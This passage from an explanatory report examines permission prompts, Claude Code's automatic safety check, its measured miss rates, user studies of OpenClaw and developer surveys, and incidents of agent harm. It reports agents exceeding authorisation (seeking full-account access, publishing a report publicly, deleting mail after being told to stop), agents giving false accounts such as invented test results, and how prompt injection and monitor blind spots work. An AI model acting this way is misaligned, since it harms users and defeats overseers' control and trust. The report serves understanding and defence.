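Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the developers they studied. Those who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review. These included destructive commands and access to personal or customer data. Diffs may help by giving a reviewer something concrete to check, but careful developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review these actions closely.

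Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then showing the whole batch for review. Seeing four offers of Thursday on one screen would have alerted the plumber at once, even if she had forgotten about the boiler, because she cannot fit four jobs into a day. A plan that began "Offer Thursday to everyone with a leak" would also have alerted her. But with batch review, the woman with the leak would have had to wait until the batch was ready.

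### How an automatic check decides

An automatic check makes the same decision but isn't subject to fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's version for programmers. Suppose a freelancer who maintains a shop's website asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project, and some are on her computer while others are on a server she shares with colleagues.

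The agent first lists the branches, which needs no review because it cannot change anything. Ordinary edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Users can also set rules that allow particular actions in advance, but the program suspends the broadest of these rules while the check is on.

Then the agent tries to delete a group of branches from the shared server. A fast filter checks the action first. The filter is a language model that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags the action, as it should here, the same model reviews the same record more slowly, reasoning through the case before it answers. It considers what the action would actually do, compares it with a list of more than twenty rules, and checks whether the user authorised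 it. The freelancer's request was vague, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer. Since the deletion would also be permanent, the check blocks it.

The agent is told why the action was refused and has to look for a safer way to continue. It might delete only the local branches, or ask her which ones she meant. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns control to the person. If it is running without a screen where a person could answer, it ends the task instead.

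The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, because they could contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those pages and files and warns the agent if something looks like prompt injection.

An agent that is trying to help can go further than anyone asked, and Anthropic gives examples from its own offices. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The check blocked both attempts.

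The plumber's problem was different. Offering a customer Thursday doesn't destroy or leak anything, and it fits the plumber's request, so a check designed to stop dangerous actions would have no reason to block the reply. If the check covers only her instructions and the agent's actions, it also has no information about her sister's boiler.

### How often the check is wrong

An automatic check can block an action it should allow, or allow one it should block. Anthropic published error rates for both when it launched auto mode. Among 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, the check blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones, or about 40. Among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it allowed 17%, or about nine.

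Reducing one kind of error increased the other. On its own, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Anthropic chose to add a slower review, which cut needless blocks to about 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses to 17% of overreaching ones.

Fifty-two actions are too few for a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but Anthropic picked them from sessions in which someone had noticed a problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" something can sound like permission for more than the user meant.

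Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They deliberately worded the tasks to leave the permitted scope unclear, and 81% of the unsafe actions got through. They stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were of a different kind. In a working week, a freelancer probably makes some requests as vague as theirs and many that are clearer.

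Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested Anthropic's check against synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the environment it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

OpenAI's check is narrower than Claude Code's because it examines only actions that would take the agent outside its permitted workspace. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. They also report that testers found commands it wrongly approved, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

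| What the testers used | Who ran the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% |
| Claude Code: 52 real overreaching actions, at launch | Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, at launch | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
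| Claude Code: deliberately ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| Codex: synthetic cases of overreach | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |

The results differ between rows largely because the tests differ. A check does well on plainly dangerous commands and much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Users can help with the latter by giving more specific instructions. "Delete the three branches on my computer that I finished in June" leaves the agent and the check much less to guess than "clean up old branches".

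Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Without the check, attacks on the newest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with OpenAI's own automatic check, succeeded 5.83% of the time, although OpenAI released a new version of that check after the test. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. His caution is reasonable, because Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it in the article announcing its new default.

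### Harm in real sessions

Laboratory tests do not show whether people who use the check end up with less damage. Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm rated at least seven out of ten, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious.

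Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

This evidence is closer to real use than any of the experiments, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 automatic ones (these numbers are invented). Then about 6.3 manual sessions in 100,000 would contain serious unrequested harm, compared with 7.2 automatic ones, which would reverse the order found among flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish the actual flagging rates, so the order across all sessions is unknown.

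People also chose their own setting, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment and with the check preventing harm, but it cannot show that switching a particular person from prompts to the check would make that person safer.

### Mail, travel and purchases

Nearly all of these figures come from programming. Most people find a command harder to read than a message to a customer. However, a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen the check across all its products, but the data in its announcement cover only Claude Code.

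*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on everyday tasks. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of mail, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven of the agent's eighteen actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included buying travel insurance, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was away. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

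People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94% of the necessary actions. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, which fits the idea that people review best what they can understand, but the studies differ too much to compare directly. Yan's sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, so nobody saw as many as fifty prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

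Some of the approvals were arguably not mistakes, since many people would welcome the agent's offer to call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but 88% of this group agreed to it. Excluding that offer, the group approved about 32% of the requests that overreached, including a third of those to read recent bank transactions.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. This group answered far fewer prompts but blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. If the model had refused all ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three necessary actions. A third group set standing rules beforehand and blocked less overreach than either of the others, mostly because their rules sent the decision back to them.

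Yan's study shows that cutting the number of prompts is not enough if the remaining ones give people no reason to look more closely. The study used actions fixed in advance and did not measure an automatic check working alone. For mail and payments, nobody has yet published error rates from real use comparable to Claude Code's.

### The new default

Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, though some saw a prompt to switch. The company also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra text that the check processes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 later extended the default to every plan for people using a terminal or the code editor VS Code.

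On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change as Claude Code the next week, for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This matters more to a sole trader than the Claude Code change because these apps handle documents, mail and other office work. Under the announced change, an automatic check replaces the permission prompt for anyone who never opens the settings. The change does not affect what starts the agent or what it can access.

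The evidence suggests that the automatic check is an improvement for people who used to approve everything without reading, but it may not be for careful reviewers. When Anthropic launched the check, it wrote that someone who carefully approves each action would arguably be worse off with it, and that it is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. The company kept that advice when it changed the default, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. A small firm's nearest equivalents are its online shop, customer database and bank account.

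## How individuals and small firms choose in practice

New users of a Claude app in late 2026 get an automatic check by default. People who installed OpenClaw earlier that year had to decide what it could access, when it had to ask for permission and how much it could spend. Many described the results on Reddit, and *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 of their posts.

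### What OpenClaw users cared about

The researchers collected about 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that contained the name OpenClaw or one of its two earlier names. A language model kept the 187,479 in which the writer described using OpenClaw or trying to. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then searched each one for an excerpt in which something that mattered to the writer was at stake. It labelled the excerpt with one of 21 values, the part of the agent involved, whether the writer's experience met that value, and any result the writer reported. Posts that did not fit this scheme were excluded.

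Suppose someone writes that OpenClaw cleared her inbox overnight but ran up a $30 bill. The model has to assign the post one main value. The post counts as a value met if that value is autonomy, but as a value unmet if it is affordability.

Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups. Five of these values accounted for 71% of the posts. The most common were autonomy (19.9%) and dependability (19.8%), followed by affordability, avoiding wasted resources, and whether ordinary people could use the agent.

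| Group of values | What the user cared about | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | What the agent does by itself, and the user's own goals and peace of mind meanwhile | 77.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for its actions | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it uses | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working, and how easily the user can repair it | 46.9% |
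| Bounded reach | What it can access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to install and use it | 42.8% |
| All posts | | 54.6% |

The researchers also compared posts according to which part of the agent they concerned. Of the 18 parts, OpenClaw's accounting for what it uses and charges had the lowest share of posts describing the value as met, at 35.3%. The wider affordability group had a higher share because it also includes posts from people who were pleased with what they saved, such as a user whose agent built replacements for applications costing $20 to $200 a month.

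Users objected to spending they couldn't see, and rarely to the price itself. One discovered that he was paying for 48 heartbeats a day that only checked whether anything was scheduled, because OpenClaw runs one every half hour by default, even when idle. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens, yet messages containing only the word "test" still sent more than 100,000. An alert arrives after the agent has spent the money, so Ma and colleagues recommend a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed.

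Posts about an agent's reach were mostly about access that users had granted or were considering granting, and seldom about damage. One person was afraid to connect OpenClaw to company data. Another ran it on a rented server so it could not access his own files. Users who liked what the agent did by itself kept giving it more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. These details come from a sample of 240 excerpts that one researcher read and grouped, so they illustrate the complaints but don't show how common each one is.

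### Satisfied with the work, unhappy with the supervision

In 44,767 of the posts, the writer also reported a result of using the agent. Whether the value was met depended more on the kind of result than on which group the value belonged to.

| Result the writer reported | Posts | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
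| Money and metered resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of watching, checking and managing | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Harm, or a clear prospect of harm, to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Users were mostly satisfied with what OpenClaw delivered but mostly dissatisfied with supervising it. This dissatisfaction appeared in all six groups of values. Even among people who wrote about what the agent did by itself, only 46.9% of the posts about supervision effort described a value as met.

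The categories produce part of this pattern. Few people write that checking an agent's work took no effort or that nothing leaked, so a category for effort or harm will attract complaints. Supervision effort was also the main result in only about 4% of these posts. The 29.4% therefore means that people who bring up the effort are usually complaining, not that seven in ten users dislike supervising OpenClaw.

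They were much happier with the controls themselves. In posts about approval steps and other points where a person can intervene, the value was met 67.7% of the time. Ma and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing gates the user sets once and records the user reads afterwards from requests the user must answer while the agent is working. One user who had OpenClaw contact strangers on his behalf was content with a single gate that let nothing go out without a human. Another complained that he kept getting permission requests on his Mac Mini for things he had already told it to do. A third ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared.

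This suggests that the plumber should have the agent ask for approval before it sends a message, but not each time it searches her mailbox, and give her a daily list of what it did.

All of these percentages are shares of posts. The researchers had no reliable way to link posts by the same author, so one enthusiastic or angry person may have written dozens of them. Reddit users who tried OpenClaw in its first months are also unlikely to resemble the small-business owners who subscribed to dots in December.

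Using a model to code the posts introduces errors. People checked 400 posts and agreed with the model on 90% to 99% of labels, depending on the kind of label, but agreement was considerably worse for rare categories. The checkers could see the model's answers before giving their own, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine the coding instructions, so the true error rate is probably higher. The gap between 77.3% for what the agent did by itself and 44.4% for limits on its access is large enough to remain despite substantial mislabelling, but the gap between 44.4% and 42.8% may not be.

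### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Companies that make agents can see how people use them, including behavior that users don't write about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

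Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. The most common reason was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked (32% of interruptions), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

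That is plausible, but some of the rise would happen anyway, because users who no longer get approval prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Nine per cent is also low. Anthropic's later study of expertise found about ten actions for each user message, so there would be roughly one interruption every 110 actions. The figures do not measure whether the user was watching during the other turns.

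The comparison has two other weaknesses. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. The data also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. That is far more than most sole traders would need, and people who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may never have used it that heavily.

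By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. This figure cannot be compared directly with February's 40%, because it counts sessions by all users that began in this one mode, while the February figure describes very experienced users who ran the agent without manual approval. By June, 62% of users had at some point either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

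Almost half (49.5%) of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Someone who was tired of approving one harmless script may have written such a rule without meaning to approve everything else, so the settings overstate how much autonomy people deliberately chose.

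The February study gives only a rough picture of work outside programming. Anthropic had a model score nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents from 1 to 10, once for independence and once for risk. Heartbeat checks on whether systems were running scored 8.0 for independence and 1.1 for risk, and watching email for urgent business messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. People might reasonably leave both jobs to an always-on agent. But trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for independence and only 2.2 for risk, which many people would find strangely low. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and the model might well have scored them as safe if it treated them as simulations.

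### What programmers let agents do

The two autumn studies of how programmers approve agents' actions also cover what they let agents do. In the October study, by Salerno and colleagues, 13 of the 18 interviewees worked at large organisations. The November survey, by Wu and colleagues, is more relevant to people who work alone, because 32.5% of its 203 developers answered as freelancers or independents, but its main results cover the whole sample.

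The practitioners in the October survey cared a great deal about what an agent could access and affect. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to let it do other things, and 82% were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment. About 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 59% would never give it email or other personal information.

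By that standard, the plumber could not use her agent at all, because the invoice job requires access to her mailbox. Programmers can follow a stricter rule because a coding agent rarely needs their mail. A sole trader often keeps the information an agent needs in the same place as the information she would least like to expose.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently agents worked on eleven activities. The share who gave agents a lot of autonomy ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for 2.1%. People may therefore have a general level of comfort with autonomy that they apply to most of their work. However, about 70% of the variation was unexplained, and some of it probably comes from individuals who trust an agent with one activity and not another.

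Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

The survey also asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 104 (59%) asked for agents to be bounded, observable or reversible:

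- **Bounded** agents work within permissions and other limits that the user sets (34% of answers).
- **Observable** agents show what they are doing and why (35%).
- **Reversible** agents make mistakes that the user can undo or contain (19%).

An answer could fall into more than one category. Reliability, which Wu and colleagues counted separately, was still the most common request, at 66%. One developer, who did not want to supervise every action, asked for tighter limits on the agent's reach in exchange for fewer prompts: "I want to decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy".

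People seem to care more about limits when they are thinking about autonomy. Of the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, and 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Part of the difference may come from having to choose just one thing.

### Trust or tiredness

People might give an agent more autonomy because they have come to trust it or because they are tired of supervising it. After an agent has handled two hundred enquiries well, its user has a reason to check the next one less closely. A user who has just stopped reading the approval prompts lacks that reason, but the data would show both users approving everything.

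The best evidence that people learn to trust agents through experience comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits with staff trusting the agent more as they saw it improve. But a model judged whether the tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's staff may be readier than most people to trust their own company's agent.

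Outside the company, 31.8% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times, and 57% said they were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. But more than three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Fatigue that affected all requests equally would not produce that difference, although respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

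The same survey has just as much evidence of tiredness. A third of respondents (33.6%) had become less careful about permission requests over time. Because of time, fatigue or too much information, 42.1% sometimes skipped the reasoning that agents display as they work, or read less of it. One interviewee seems to have skipped review because of tight deadlines, not because the agent had earned more trust. They described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work and shipping it once a test passed.

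In the November survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers who were more burdened by approval requests and other interruptions were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. This is consistent with fatigue, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match), and Wu and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction.

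Some evidence fits both explanations. One of Salerno's interviewees worried about permissions until he noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." He may have learned that the requests were safe, or he may have got used to approving them. The figures on bypassed checks are also ambiguous, because nobody recorded why people turned the checks off. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, said in an article promoting Claude Code's automatic check that it adopted the check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks altogether.

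Trust seems to better explain what people hand over and how that grows over months, while tiredness seems to better explain how they answer individual prompts, especially given Claude Code's 97% approval rate and the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. The two also reinforce each other, since a person who trusts an agent has less reason to read its fiftieth request. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give people the same agent with the same record and vary only the number of prompts. As a first step, Wu and colleagues propose testing whether people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

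Even trust based on experience with an agent can be misplaced on the next job. Summer Yue had watched OpenClaw follow her instructions for weeks in a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. An agent's record is good evidence of how it will do similar work with similar access, so the plumber would learn little about how her agent would handle refunds from two hundred enquiries it had handled well.

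### What surveys of small firms measure

Most of these findings concern programmers or early enthusiasts. Surveys of small firms reach more ordinary users, but they usually cover AI use in general, so a café owner who asks a chatbot for a slogan and one whose agent answers customers all night both count as users.

Official figures for AI use by businesses are the lowest. TechInformed reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in a Census Bureau survey that ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Larger firms used it more, with 37% of those with at least 250 employees doing so. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026) draws on a 2024 credit survey in which nearly 40% of small firms used AI or planned to.

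Polls by businesses and their representatives show much higher rates of AI use. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) puts use at 76%, though only 14% of firms had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The SBE Council, which campaigns for small businesses, found that 82% of more than 500 employers used at least one AI tool, according to ColoradoBiz.

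| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2025–26, from TechInformed | US businesses of all sizes that use AI | 17–20% |
| Credit survey, 2024, from the San Francisco Fed | Small firms that use AI or plan to | Nearly 40% |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2025, from TechInformed | Small businesses that use AI | 58% |
| The same survey | Small businesses that use AI chatbots | 44% |
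| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Small businesses that use AI | 76% |
| SBE Council, from ColoradoBiz | Small employers with at least one AI tool | 82% |

These surveys differ in their questions, dates and respondents, so the gap between 17% and 82% is not a trend. Firms that answer a technology poll may also use more technology than those that don't. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small firms' payments to AI services from 2019 to 2025 instead of relying on what owners say. However, payment records leave out free tools and don't show whether a firm uses a ChatGPT subscription to draft a letter or to run an agent.

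Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, asked small and medium-sized businesses specifically about agents, according to TechInformed, but this is a vendor's poll. None of the official sources here separates agents from chatbots or gives figures for agent use in firms of one or two people. The closest evidence on how sole traders choose comes from the freelancers in Wu's survey, who write software, and from OpenClaw's users on Reddit, whose occupations the study did not record.

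## How an agent can harm the person who runs it alone

Only about 2% of the Reddit posts that reported a result of using OpenClaw were mainly about harm, but individual cases show how it happens.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first he had it send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to Apple's iMessage. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The agent had already been running on a schedule, but the wider access let it bother other people. Boyd blamed the software, which he called half-baked. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that he has since added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code, which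 few sole traders could do.

### How delay multiplies an error

If an agent repeats an error at a steady rate, the loss is:

actions per hour × hours until someone notices × loss per action

Suppose an agent sends 12 wrong emails an hour and each costs $5 to fix. The loss is $60 if its owner notices after one hour and $480 if she notices after eight. If the error starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and she finds it at 6 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours have passed and the loss is $3,600.

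An owner can catch errors sooner without watching constantly. If she checks every eight hours, and an error is equally likely to start at any moment between checks, it runs for four hours on average and costs $240. Checking twice as often halves that. A cap on the number of actions limits the daily loss even if she never checks. If each wrong email costs $5, an agent limited to twenty emails a day can lose at most $100 a day, but on busy days any customers after the twentieth have to wait.

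The formula works less well for harm that happens all at once. An agent that sends a customer list to a stranger does most of the damage within a second, no matter how soon the owner finds out. The formula also assumes that the owner can stop the agent as soon as she notices the problem, which is not always true.

### Misunderstood instructions

The plumber might tell her agent to clear out last year's quotes when she wants them archived. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes cases of agents deleting files that users had asked them to archive or rename. In another case, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

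The study covers 290 public reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrations of a possible attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. In 76 of the 290 reports the agent pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it went beyond what the user had asked. Some reports involve both.

| What happened | Share of cases |
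|---|---|
| The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| The agent recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| The agent gave a false account, such as invented test results | 11% |
| The user noticed at once | 83% |
| The user noticed later | 10% |
| The user did not find out | 8% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
| Some or all of the loss was permanent | 40% |

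These percentages cover the 207 cases of confirmed harm or demonstrated attack, and each leaves out cases where the answer is unknown. They do not measure how often agents damage files, because people who lose something have more reason to write about it, and unnoticed damage rarely produces a report. Many of these users were probably at their computers when the files disappeared, so the share who noticed at once would probably be lower for an agent that works at night. The owner could not count on the agent to tell her about the loss.

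Backups limit this kind of loss even when nobody is watching the agent, as long as the agent cannot alter them. Git, which many programmers use to keep earlier versions of their work, stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. It also doesn't cover files outside the project. If the plumber backed up every night to a disk the agent could not reach, she could still lose a day's work, and restoring everything would also undo her own changes since the last backup.

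A backup can't undo a sent email, so the owner can let the agent draft messages but not send them. She then has to send every message herself, and a customer who writes about a leak on Saturday gets no answer until she picks up her phone.

The researchers also built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. This is a laboratory result. The method also delays the work of an always-on agent, because changes it makes overnight do not take effect until the owner reviews them.

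### Instructions lost from memory

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her mail after losing her instruction to wait for approval. The instruction was removed by compaction, which shortens the record of a long session. Her screenshot, which Willison describes, shows her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept deleting mail. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later told her that it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

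The evidence for this case is Yue's own posts and screenshots. Hindustan Times does not report whether she recovered the mail. Mail services often keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so some of the loss may have been temporary. She noticed the problem within minutes but could not stop the agent from her phone. The hours in the delay formula should therefore run until someone stops the agent, which can be later than when someone notices the problem.

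When Yue asked about her rule afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had broken it. That is hard to reconcile with her explanation that the program had lost the instruction. But her question repeated the rule, so the agent may have been agreeing with what it had just read. The agent also saved a stricter rule in its memory file, which may help, but the model can still fail to follow a saved rule. In the file-damage study, 38 reports involved instructions that the agent ignored and 28 involved instructions that were no longer in the record. According to the study, a better model alone cannot solve the problem of missing instructions.

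Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry conference in March and argued that if Meta's head of AI safety had trouble, everyone should ask how to make these systems trustworthy (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that her earlier test had made her overconfident. That test could not have revealed the problem because its inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

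An always-on agent builds up a longer record, so the program shortens it more often and has more chances to lose an instruction. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was gone. Yue wanted only suggestions, so she would have lost little beyond having to archive the mail by hand. The plumber would lose more, because an agent with read-only access could not label enquiries or save drafts in her mailbox.

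### Text planted by strangers

Anyone who knows the plumber's email address can send her agent text to read. An on-demand agent that answers the weekend's enquiries on Monday reads the same planted message that an always-on agent would have read on Saturday, but the plumber is there when it does. An always-on agent may also open pages and files that she never asked it to look at.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one to succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1% is only an example, and automatic checks can lower it. Willison considers even 99% protection a failing grade in security because an attacker, unlike a random accident, can keep looking for the case that the protection misses.

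Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against giving one agent access to three things: private data, text from outside, and a way to send data out. A stranger's text can then lead the agent to send the stranger that data. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Makers often fix a leak in their own product by blocking the agent from sending data out, but Willison points out that they cannot protect a user who combines tools from several makers. The plumber would take this risk if she connected her mailbox to an agent that could also use the web freely.

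Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning. Within one session, an agent may do any two of the following without supervision: process untrustworthy text, use private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a job needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Willison is stricter with users who combine their own tools, telling them to avoid combining all three at all. Meta's third function is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting files.

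Meta explains the rule with an imaginary email assistant. The last column of the table applies it to the plumber.

| Function the agent gives up | How the email assistant would work | What the plumber would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy text | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Private data | It works without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Replies based on her calendar, prices and past jobs |
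| Changes and outside communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Replies to new customers while she is busy or asleep |

The first two options would make the agent almost useless for enquiries, because new customers are strangers and she can't offer them a date without her calendar. If she gave up unsupervised sending, replies would be slower, but she would still have finished drafts. Willison also considers the ability to send data out the easiest of his three to restrict.

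The choice can change during a job. Meta says an agent can safely research on the open web if it loses its outside connection before it opens private systems. The plumber could use an on-demand agent this way, first to compare the prices of boiler parts online and then, once it is disconnected, to prepare a quote from her own records. An always-on agent that watches for new mail cannot stop reading outside text for long.

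The rule is also hard to apply to an always-on agent because it covers one session, and a new session is supposed to start with a fresh record. Wang and colleagues warn that harmful text saved in an agent's memory can affect its decisions long after the original source has disappeared. A harmful message saved on Monday could therefore influence the agent's work in a new session on Thursday. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits poorly with background work, where human approval may be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, so a plumber's agent could still promise Thursday to four customers even if the plumber followed the rule.

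OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that makes it harder for data to leave by limiting the requests the agent can send to the web and other services. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting in June, when OpenAI began offering it on personal accounts, because it relies on fixed restrictions rather than another model's judgement. With the setting on, users lose agent mode and deep research, and ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI warns that data could still leave through connected apps or by undiscovered methods.

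Most of the evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers who tested products, not from people who lost data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects demonstrations against Notion's agents in September 2025, Anthropic's Cowork in January 2026 and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May. In July, a researcher got ordinary Claude chat to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability. In the file-damage study, prompt injection was a cause in 21 of the 290 reports, and security researchers supplied the cases in which users never learned of the harm.

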